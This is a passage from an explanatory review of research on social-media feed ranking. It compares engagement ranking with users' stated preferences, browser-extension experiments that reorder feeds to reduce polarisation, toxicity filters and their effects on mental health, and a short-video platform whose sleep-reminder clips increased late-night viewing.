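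The two feeds differed in more than their use of predicted engagement. Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds (about 8% of posts) and 151 times in the chronological ones (about 1%). Platformer had just reported that Twitter was boosting his posts with special code, which Musk denied. Reuters appeared only 14 times in the ranked feeds and 532 times in the chronological ones, probably because a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. Some of the extra anger in the ranked feeds, compared with the chronological ones, could therefore come from a deliberate boost to Musk's posts or from the chronological feeds' surplus of news headlines.

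The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated about 18 posts in a row for $10, which is not much like ordinary scrolling.

### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues built the third feed from the ten posts with the highest stated preference among the roughly 18 each person had rated, breaking ties at random. They did not preregister this analysis and call it exploratory. The table compares this feed with the engagement-ranked feed and with a variant that also counts hostility. All effects are in standard deviations relative to the chronological feed.

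| Outcome | Engagement ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken by hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's out-group | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
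| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The large gain in the last row is partly a result of using the same answers to choose the posts and to score them. A real platform has to choose posts before it knows the answers. On average, people said yes to about 11 of their 18 posts, so a typical participant had enough wanted posts to fill all ten places.

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that engagement ranking had added, but it barely changed how often users saw attacks on their political opponents. Users mostly rejected posts from the other side and attacks on their own side, but were much more tolerant of attacks on their opponents. These attacks made up 34% of political posts in the engagement-ranked feed and 33% in the one ranked by stated preference. Users' feelings about either political group did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

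This result casts doubt on the idea that asking people what they want will correct the biases in their clicks. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which engagement ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced the effect. People may endorse their political bias on reflection, in which case a feed that respected their considered wishes would show them less of the other side without manipulating them. The result may also partly reflect a shortage of civil posts from opponents among the 18 available, about half of which an engagement algorithm had selected.

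The variant in the last column subtracts half a point from any post that expresses hostility. A hostile post that the user wants still scores 0.5, more than any post they feel indifferent about, so hostility only affects the order among posts the user rated the same. The penalty halved the share of political posts attacking the user's opponents, to 17%, without reducing stated preference.

The ranking could reduce hostility without giving up any stated preference because three possible answers leave many ties among 18 posts. A platform that predicts preferences on a fine scale would have almost no ties, so it would have to decide how much predicted preference to give up for each reduction in hostility.

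The researchers assembled the two rebuilt feeds after people had finished the survey, and nobody has ever used either one, so their effect on clicks, time spent or retention is unknown. Twitter's chronological feed doesn't help estimate that effect because it contains different posts. The rebuilt feeds could easily get fewer replies from angry users and more visits from contented ones.

### Predicting survey answers

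A platform can't ask every user about every post, but it can survey a small random sample, train a model to predict the answers, and rank posts using those predictions alongside predicted clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that they already used item-level surveys.

One of them reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. If answers and predictions follow a bell curve, the post with the higher prediction would get the better rating in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But a feed selects from many candidates, and if the correlation held for all of them, users would rate the top 1% by predicted answer about 0.5 standard deviations above average. A weak model can therefore improve a feed overall even though it is often wrong about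 individual posts. Its accuracy also varies between users and topics, and it may do worse on posts about politics than on posts about cats.

The wording of a survey changes the answers. Practitioners have found significant differences between answers to whether a post makes the user angry and whether it would make people angry, and between whether the user likes a post and whether they think it is good for the world. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube offers mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

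A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may well be a good reason, but it makes the answers closer to a quality score than to a record of what each user wants for themselves.

The published effects on content look useful. When Facebook included predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question in its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

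If people answer thoughtfully, surveys can distinguish posts they were glad to see from posts that only held their attention. But people will say they want something whether the taste for it is long-standing or was created by the feed, so surveys can't tell the two apart. Questions about single items also don't measure whether the total time was well spent. Someone might think each of sixty one-minute videos was worth watching and still regret the hour.

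### Buttons and settings

Users can also state preferences without a survey, by muting a word, tapping "see less" or switching to a chronological feed. Apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users on most platforms use such controls. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% had opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with methods such as prompts and more visible buttons.

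Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, and 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The default seems to have mattered more than most users' preferences, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many people wanted the counts hidden.

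Users rarely give explicit feedback, but it can be valuable in ranking. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict dislike from negative feedback such as closing a post. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But people who use controls aren't a random sample, and some report or dismiss posts to suppress opponents rather than to improve their own feed.

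*CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting people type what they want, which could capture wishes that no menu of buttons covers. Participants at the workshop warned that people who seldom press a button may be even less willing to write a sentence.

### Anchoring value to one reliable signal

A rare but reliable signal can help interpret common ones. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used Twitter's "See less often" button as such a signal, which they call an anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on something they value, and used it to estimate how much value other actions indicate.

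If pressing the button otherwise depends only on whether the user has seen or opened the item, the calculation reduces to

P(valued | actions) = 1 − (button rate after those actions) / (button rate for unwanted items).

As a hypothetical example, suppose users press the button on 2% of the items they don't want and 0.1% of the items they retweet. The probability that they value a retweeted item is then 1 − 0.1/2, or 95%.

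Clicks are harder to interpret because people often open an item to find out whether they want it. If users press the button on 3% of the items they have opened, the formula gives a −50% probability that they want an opened item, which is impossible. The researchers' simplest model ignored links between actions, such as opening an item and pressing the button, and produced mostly negative values. They fixed this by letting the button rate for unwanted items depend on whether the user had opened them. If that rate is 8.6% for opened items, the same 3% implies a probability of about 65%.

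Researchers fitted the full model to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. It estimated a 65% probability that a user valued an item they clicked on, compared with 93% for a reply and 95% for lingering more than 12 seconds. The method learned from the data how much weight to give each behavior, whereas teams normally set these weights by hand.

The percentages depend on a bold assumption. No one can observe which items were unwanted, so the researchers compared items Twitter had sent at random with items an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random items and half of those the algorithm chose. They call this a rough heuristic and note that an algorithm trained to attract clicks could raise clicks without raising value.

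The anchor can separate curiosity from appreciation only if disappointed users press the button, so it misses content that people regret but never reject. The high score for lingering is therefore open to Narayanan's objection to ranking by dwell time.

The test also covered only notifications, which most users received less than once a day, and not the feed. The researchers deliberately reported no engagement figures, because a measure of value that differs from engagement can't be judged by engagement alone. This is fair, but it leaves the cost to the platform unknown. They suggested checking the scores against survey answers or the number of people who leave, but did neither.

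### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the timing of users' return visits to judge whether recommendations are valuable to them. The name refers to the same reflective system as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Milli and colleagues describe the method as modelling the times of visits with a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen, to assess whether recommendations match users' reflective preferences.

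This signal is attractive because every user supplies it without answering any questions. But the model can separate impulsive use from valued use only if they produce different patterns of visits. For example, a gripping clip might bring someone back the next morning and then be forgotten, while a good recipe might keep bringing them back for months.

Habit and links from friends would blur the pattern, as they do for retention in general. A survey could catch some of these cases.

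### X since the audit

X has changed its ranking considerably since February 2023. In April of that year, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the model in the code X released in 2025 predicts 15. They also found that the 2023 releases multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but its ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status and may give it some weight.

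The 2025 code also lets Grok, X's own language model, attach 13 annotations to each post. They include judgements about spam and low quality, and the code can use some of the annotations to remove posts or as inputs to the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer could not establish how Grok reaches these judgements. They also could not tell whether X has switched this layer on, because it is off by default and the release didn't include the actual settings. One annotation records whether a post leans left or right, but the released code only counts it for statistics.

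The 2025 release set all 30 ranking weights to zero, with the real values held elsewhere. The weights X published in August 2026 address that gap, although outsiders can't confirm that X uses the code or settings it publishes. If Mick has read them correctly, the heavy penalty for "not interested" gives a rarely used control a large influence on the feed.

Later audits mostly examine what the feed contains. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarises recent ones as finding that X amplifies low-credibility and political content (citing Ye and colleagues, 2025, among others) and that its timeline favours emotional and toxic posts. These findings broadly agree with the 2023 audit's findings on anger and hostility, but they don't update its preference figures, which would require asking users again.

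*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that the algorithmic feed affected how much election content, partisan skew and low-quality information people saw, but that these effects were small compared with the differences between left- and right-leaning networks of followed accounts. Its data come from the 2022 US midterm election, just before the platform's major changes. Following an account is a kind of stated preference, and it is the most widely used control. But whom people follow depends partly on the ranking, as Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed.

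## Reordering feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X

The feeds that Milli and colleagues rebuilt from survey answers existed only in a dataset, but a browser extension can change what people see while they use the real site. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used one to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously, around the 2024 US presidential election. The rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two main parties. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, and rated their experience slightly worse.

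### How an extension changes a feed

When someone opens Facebook in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from the company's servers. The extension intercepts the reply and sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server. A program there reorders the batch, and sometimes deletes posts or inserts new ones, before the page displays it. A batch held 50 posts on Reddit and X, while Facebook's held 45 in two parts. Advertisements kept their positions, as did pictures and videos without text. Anyone who scrolled past the first batch saw later posts in the platform's order.

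Sending posts through a server slows the feed, which could itself drive people away, so the control group's posts went through the same server. It returned every batch after half a second, whether or not it had changed anything. With other delays, people in all groups typically waited one or two seconds. For at least two weeks after sign-up, the extension changed no posts and recorded each person's normal use. The researchers then compared how much treated users' behavior changed from this baseline with how much control users' behavior did.

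An outside researcher can test any ranking this way and publish the result without a company's permission. But the extension works only in a desktop browser and on people who agree to install it. It also can't change what everybody else posts.

About 255,000 people started a screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first questionnaire. The researchers offered them $5 for each of two later surveys and a chance to win $500. They randomly assigned roughly 1,300 to 1,450 people to each algorithm and 2,700 to the control group.

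### The five algorithms

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both political sides appreciate, whereas engagement ranking can favour a post that one side loves and the other detests. Suppose Democrats rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 1, while both rate another post 3. Both posts average 3, but a bridging score that takes the lower rating gives the first post 1 and the second 3. X uses the bridging idea in Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts.

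The Diverse Approval algorithm works this way, except that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini predicts the ratings. The algorithm replaces every post about political or social issues with one that the model predicts both average Democrats and average Republicans would rate at least 3 for being valuable, interesting and engaging. If such posts make up less than 15% of the batch, it adds more. The researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions against the opinions of real partisans.

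Uprank Bridging looks for bridging qualities in the text itself. Classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit score each post or comment for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the algorithm sorts by the average. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for hostile content:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The "persuasion" score averages scores for fearmongering, stereotyping and a blend of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The "toxicity" score averages scores for general toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats. In an invented example, a thoughtful but insulting post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity. Its overall score is 0.1, so it ranks below a bland post that scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for the other two. Uprank Bridging would rank the insulting post higher. Both algorithms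 moved posts by an average of about 30% of the batch, or 15 places on X.

Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also looks for posts in which a source the user usually agrees with says something the user disagrees with, or the reverse. The designers reasoned that people overestimate how extreme their opponents are and listen more readily to a correction from their own side.

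Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, without removing any existing posts. The added posts match the topics in each person's feed and make up at most 15% of the posts that person sees in a day. Half of them come from moderate outlets, a quarter from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

Diverse Approval, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News won a competition judged by academics. The organisers added the two Jigsaw-based algorithms themselves, with some funding from Jigsaw. The Jigsaw-based algorithms started on 6 September 2024, and the competition winners started a month later on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. The study ran for six months, but people had spent only three to four months with an altered feed by the final survey in mid-January.

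### Polarisation and user experience

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party relative to one's own. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The researchers combined the gaps between the answers into an index. Across all five algorithms it fell by 0.027 SD, with a 95% interval of −0.051 to −0.003. (The intervals in this section follow from the published standard errors.)

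| Algorithm | Change in polarisation, SD (95% interval) | Change in experience score, SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to +0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to +0.012) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to +0.021) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to +0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to +0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to +0.025) |
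| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| All five | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

On the temperature scale alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so this would reverse two and a half years of growth. But the uncertainty interval runs from a narrowing of 3 degrees to a widening of 0.1, so the true effect could be a reversal of five years of growth or no reversal at all. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, although neither half is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own.

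Excluding the participants who had used X before the intervention shrinks the overall effect to 0.015 SD, and it is no longer significant. Most of the benefit may have come from changing the feed on X, but the smaller sample also makes the estimate less precise.

Piccardi and colleagues had earlier used an extension to push hostile partisan posts down the feed on X for ten days. According to Stray and colleagues, that reduced polarisation by the equivalent of 2.1 degrees. Levy asked Facebook users to follow news outlets from the other political side, which reduced it by 0.96 degrees. By contrast, the 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies, which tested blunter changes such as a chronological feed, found no detectable effect on polarisation. Three small effects in the same direction make it more likely that the content of a feed has some influence. One-off interventions, such as a conversation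 or a quiz, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects tend to fade, whereas a ranking can stay in place indefinitely.

The experience score combines four questions about the previous two weeks: whether people had a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, came across something that affected them negatively, or saw something bad for the world. Either fewer good experiences or more bad ones would lower the score, though the abstract describes the fall as an increase in negative experiences. The fall was larger in standard deviations than the fall in polarisation, and came mostly from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. It was concentrated among Democrats, at about 0.05 SD compared with 0.015 SD for everyone else.

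Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their views. Challenging Stereotypes may also have removed political posts that people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had not tested the rankings on users beforehand, so a platform could perhaps avoid some of the damage with ordinary product testing.

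General well-being, measured with five questions about mood, energy and sleep, changed by −0.003 SD, with an interval of −0.040 to +0.034. By the usual sample-size rule, an experiment this precise can reliably detect only true effects of about 0.05 SD or larger. Large benefits or harms are therefore unlikely, but small ones remain possible.

### What happened to engagement

The paper's title claims less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", but the loss of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook was 6.5% of the 5.6 minutes a day that participants spent there on their computers.

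| | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use, minutes a day | 5.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Published overall change, minutes a day (95% interval) | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.11) | −0.20 (−0.34 to −0.05) | +0.32 (+0.17 to +0.47) |
| Overall change in per cent (95% interval) | −6.5% (−11% to −2%) | −11% (−18% to −3%) | +11% (+6% to +16%) |
| Uprank Bridging | −5.5% | −11% | +5% |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −6.6% | −12% | +16% |
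| Challenging Stereotypes | −8.3% | −8% | +12% |
| Diverse Approval | +1.2% | +1% | −17% |
| Add News | −6.9% | −2% | +6% |

Read literally, the title's claim is right for X but wrong for Facebook and Reddit. Facebook's owner is unlikely to consider a 6.5% loss small, given that YouTube tracked a 0.5% fall in watch time from demoting trashy videos. Facebook lost about 7% with each of the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarisation.

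The paper reports a loss of about 2% across all three platforms, with an interval from a 5% loss to no change. This total isn't the sum of the platform figures, and the paper doesn't explain why. Adding up the platform figures gives a loss under every algorithm, from about 1% for "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" to 4% for "Diverse Approval". The gain on X wouldn't offset the losses for the companies that own Facebook and Reddit.

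The overall changes in time spent may not describe all five algorithms. Stray and colleagues present them as an average across every algorithm, but they match the separate estimate for the two Jigsaw-based algorithms to within 0.001 minutes on each platform. The statistical model could be the reason. It compares people on the same date who are the same number of days into their intervention, and the control group's days are counted from September, when the Jigsaw-based algorithms started. Most people whose algorithm started in October would then have no match among the controls and contribute almost nothing to the result. A plain average of the five separate estimates gives smaller changes, about −5% on Facebook, −7% on Reddit and +4% on X.

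The margins of error for time may also be too narrow. The researchers calculated them with a method that gains precision from the large number of days in the data. But the experiment assigned people, not days, to groups, and people's habits can undergo lasting changes for unrelated reasons, such as a new job or an election. Suppose that, for such reasons, each participant's average use of X changed over the autumn, and that these changes had an SD of 8 minutes a day. This is plausible, because use before the experiment had an SD of about 23 minutes across participants. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 2,700 would then be about 0.22 minutes, nearly three times the published one, and the increase on X would not be significant.

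The team says it doesn't know why X gained while Facebook and Reddit lost. X's ranking may have been further from maximising time spent, so a change could more easily improve it. People may also have moved between platforms, since the extension altered all three at once. Among participants who had not used X beforehand, the estimated change on Facebook was close to zero, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a company that adopted one of these rankings alone could see quite different results.

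Time spent and actions also did not change in step. The Challenging Stereotypes algorithm increased likes, comments, shares and similar actions by about 11% across the three platforms, but made people's reported experience worse. A company that judged the five algorithms by those actions would have ranked this one first.

### Limits of the extension

Just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The extension recorded about ten minutes on the three platforms, because it didn't track phone use. People who found the altered feed dull may have switched to Facebook on their phones, in which case Facebook lost less than it appears. Stray and colleagues expect a larger drop in polarisation if a platform changed the feed on every device, partly because less polarised users share less polarising content and creators would adapt to the new ranking.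 The effect on engagement might also be larger, but the experiment doesn't show whether engagement would rise or fall.

Nearly half of those who installed the extension removed it within a week, before the new rankings started, so the rankings can't have caused this. The volunteers who remained were unusually patient, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so it probably didn't bias the comparison between them. However, people who removed the extension disappeared from the data whether or not they still used Facebook, so the experiment can't measure retention.

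The platforms also kept ranking posts by engagement, so the extension mostly rearranged posts they had already picked from a much larger pool. Even the algorithms that inserted posts left most of the feed unchanged. This is a milder change than abandoning engagement ranking, which may be why it reduced time spent on Facebook by much less than the 20% that Guess and colleagues measured with a chronological feed.

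### Hiding toxic posts

Removing hostile content outright produced a larger loss on Facebook. The toxicity filter that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested on 742 people hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic. It hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter.

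A simple comparison of two groups of about 370 people can reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.2 SD. The researchers' combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD, so the finding depends heavily on the extra precision they gained by measuring each person's use beforehand. They also checked whether treated users had shifted to their phones. On Twitter, where the researchers could see which device people posted from, treated users posted less from their phones too.

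People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so the filter probably saved them little time overall.

To find out why toxic posts hold attention, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase, even though they weren't paid to do so. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts later. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. Profanity made no difference to the amount they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than a clean version. Hateful posts therefore look like the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which people keep eating even when they would rather stop, but people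 may simply enjoy profane posts.

The evidence on welfare was thus mixed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the trade-off between toxicity and engagement in the abstract but removed from it the statement that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned.

### Effects on mental health

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25). This is the opposite of what we would expect if toxic posts draw people in against their better judgement. They used a similar filter on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, in one wave during the 2024 election campaign and another in the summer of 2025. It cut the toxic share of what people saw from about 8% to almost nothing. At the start, 31%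 of the sample had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, and the filter increased the share with such symptoms by 12 percentage points.

An emptier feed doesn't seem to explain the harm, because half of the control group lost a similar share of posts at random and their symptoms did not change. The harm was still visible after twelve weeks.

The researchers think the filter cut people off from their social circle. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, although fewer people answered that question because the researchers added it after the first wave's main survey. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. The estimated effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. People may prefer to know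 if a cousin is having a furious argument about immigration. The researchers suggest that platforms could put a warning on toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them.

It is too early to conclude that toxic posts are good for people. The analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and an experiment of this precision can reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or more. Significant results from such experiments tend to overstate the true effect. In the much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" algorithm changed general well-being by only 0.003 SD (interval −0.050 to +0.056). That algorithm moved hostile posts down instead of hiding them, and the challenge's questionnaire did not cover clinical symptoms, so both results may be right.

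Together, the mental-health study and the earlier filter experiment suggest that hiding toxic posts could reduce the time users spend on a platform and leave some of them feeling worse. However, the mental-health study did not examine engagement, and the filter experiment did not track participants' symptoms. The usual assumption that a company gives up engagement in exchange for its users' welfare needs testing separately for each kind of content.

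### Attitudes are different from tastes

These experiments measured political attitudes and mood, whereas the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues concerned induced shifts in what people want to see. Either can change without the other. For example, a person can come to dislike Republicans less and still want to see the same videos.

Two findings come closer to measuring tastes. In the first filter experiment, people's own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. They may have come to like insults less, or just had fewer to answer. In the mental-health study, researchers offered some participants three harmless X accounts to follow, and others the same three plus one that posted toxic political content. Participants said only how many they would like to follow, so nobody had to admit to wanting the toxic one, and the difference between the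 two groups' averages showed how popular it was. The study found no evidence that people sought out toxic accounts to compensate for the filter.

A direct test of whether the reordered feeds changed users' tastes would give treated and control users the same feed after the experiment and compare what they chose. During the experiment the groups saw different posts, so their clicks would differ even if their tastes had not changed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began removing its extension automatically in February 2025, which ruled out such a test. It recorded 196 million posts and 84 million actions, but its team had not yet analysed the text when it announced the results.

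The experiment also set out to change people's attitudes. Participants agreed to "small changes" in what they saw, but the recruitment survey didn't mention the aim of reducing their hostility towards the other party. If manipulation is defined by the user's own judgement, whether this counts depends on whether participants would endorse the result. Many would presumably be glad to feel warmer towards their opponents, though fewer might welcome feeling cooler towards their own side, and none of the surveys included a question about this. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms designed to shift attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions. Some of the team are now building similar feeds for the social network Bluesky, where users would choose one themselves.

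## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In the extension experiments, the platforms' own recommenders kept running and presumably kept learning from what people clicked. Such learning might undo a protective measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports on a Chinese short-video platform that showed people clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and part of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

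### The campaign

The platform, which the paper doesn't name, has over 400 million daily users. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on it, gets about 400 videos and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short, friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time for bed.

The recommender ranked the sleep clips against other videos by scores that depend partly on the time of day. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the clips' scores for treated users, so a clip that would normally have ranked too low could appear in the feed. The bonus ended once a clip had appeared, so no user got more than one boosted clip.

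The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, with a random 10% of users in the treatment group. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated and 100,000 control users, all active on the first day, and followed them for eight more weeks. A clip reached 18.5% of the treated users and, through the ordinary ranking, 2.3% of the control group.

The paper's standard errors give 95% intervals of 13.9% to 15.6% for the rise in late-night use and 1.8% to 2.5% for the rise in total use. Like the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's margins for time spent, these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each user's days were independent. The table uses the paper's weekly figures, which avoid this problem.

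| Period | Late-night use (95% interval) | Total use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) | +2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) |
| 1 week later | +6.9% (5.1 to 8.8) | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| 4 weeks later | +4.9% (3.2 to 6.7) | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.9) |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) | +0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) |

The lasting increase in late-night use is clear, but the increase in total use is barely distinguishable from zero after the campaign week. Even the initial 2% increase in total use is only about two minutes a day for a typical user.

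These averages include the four-fifths of treated users who never saw a clip. If the campaign affected only people who saw one, a single clip of under 30 seconds raised their late-night use by 93% that week. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

The reminder may have worked as intended on some people. Among the third of users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but this difference was only marginally significant.

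### How a reminder could retrain the recommender

Luo and colleagues propose that the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. These users had few chances to watch or skip such videos, so the logs contained little data that could correct the mistake. The boost then showed them a celebrity. Their responses entered the training data, and the recommender continued to show them more celebrity videos and related entertainment after the boost ended. They watched for longer because these recommendations suited them better.

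Recommenders often learn about people's tastes by showing them items they may not like, which engineers call exploration. Luo and colleagues describe the campaign as forced exploration because it made the system show something its normal ranking would have skipped.

They use a mathematical model to explain why ordinary use would not have corrected the mistake. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and m₀ the system's estimate of it, which is also the share in the feed. Leaving out random noise, new data move the estimate to

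m = (1 − ω) × m₀ + ω × θ,

where ω runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the data are more informative. Changing the feed has a cost, such as retraining or engineering work, so the platform does so only if m differs from m₀ by more than some threshold. The range of estimates within the threshold is the inaction zone.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the ideal share θ is 50%, the system's estimate is 20% and the threshold is 10 percentage points. Routine data, with ω = 0.2, move the estimate to 26%, which is too small a change to alter the feed. Data from the campaign, with ω = 0.5, move it to 35%, which is enough to alter the feed. In the simplest version of the model, viewing is proportional to 1 − (θ − share)², so the new feed raises viewing by about 7%, from 0.91 to 0.98.

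Luo and colleagues don't claim that anyone could find this threshold in the platform's software, and the experiment doesn't test for it directly. A recommender without a threshold would also have learned faster from the campaign than from routine data, but it would gradually have corrected its mistakes about control users too, closing the gap between the groups. With a threshold, those mistakes would persist and the gap should last. The gap in late-night use roughly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign, which seems to fit gradual learning better, although a fading habit could produce the same pattern.

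### Evidence for the mechanism

The boost reached its intended audience. About a third of users never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Among them, treated and control users were about equally likely to see a clip (1.9% and 1.8%) and spent about the same time on the app. Together with the random assignment, the lack of a difference in this group makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase in use, but it doesn't show how.

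The main evidence that the recommender learned is that the feed's contents changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher for treated users than for control users, and the share of anime was 2.5% higher. The share of videos about cars was 1.8% lower, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that celebrity fans had often seen before the experiment tended to gain more, as would be expected if the recommender had inferred a taste for light entertainment.

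However, celebrity videos' share of the feed rose by only 0.6%, from 2.03% to 2.04%. At 400 videos a day, that is one extra celebrity video every three weeks. Even if the whole increase went to people who saw a clip because of the campaign, they each got only about two extra a week. That seems too small to explain much of the additional viewing, so most of it would have to come from other categories or from better choices within each category.

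The category shifts could also be a result of the late nights rather than their cause. The ranking takes the time of day into account, and people watching at 3 a.m. may well get more games and less news than people watching at noon. If treated users stayed up later for any reason, their daily mix of videos would change even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

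Treated users also watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, whether or not the category was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had become better at choosing videos within categories, but the reason may instead be that tired people swipe less.

The evidence from differences between users is weaker. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. They expected the biggest change in the middle groups, reasoning that the system had already correctly identified the fans and the uninterested. During the campaign, the celebrity share of the feed barely changed for the group that had received the most, rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the next two groups, and rose by 0.6% in the two that had received the least. None of the other groups differed significantly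 from the top one. The theory could also have explained the biggest change being among users who had received the least celebrity content, since they might have been the most underserved.

### Rival explanations

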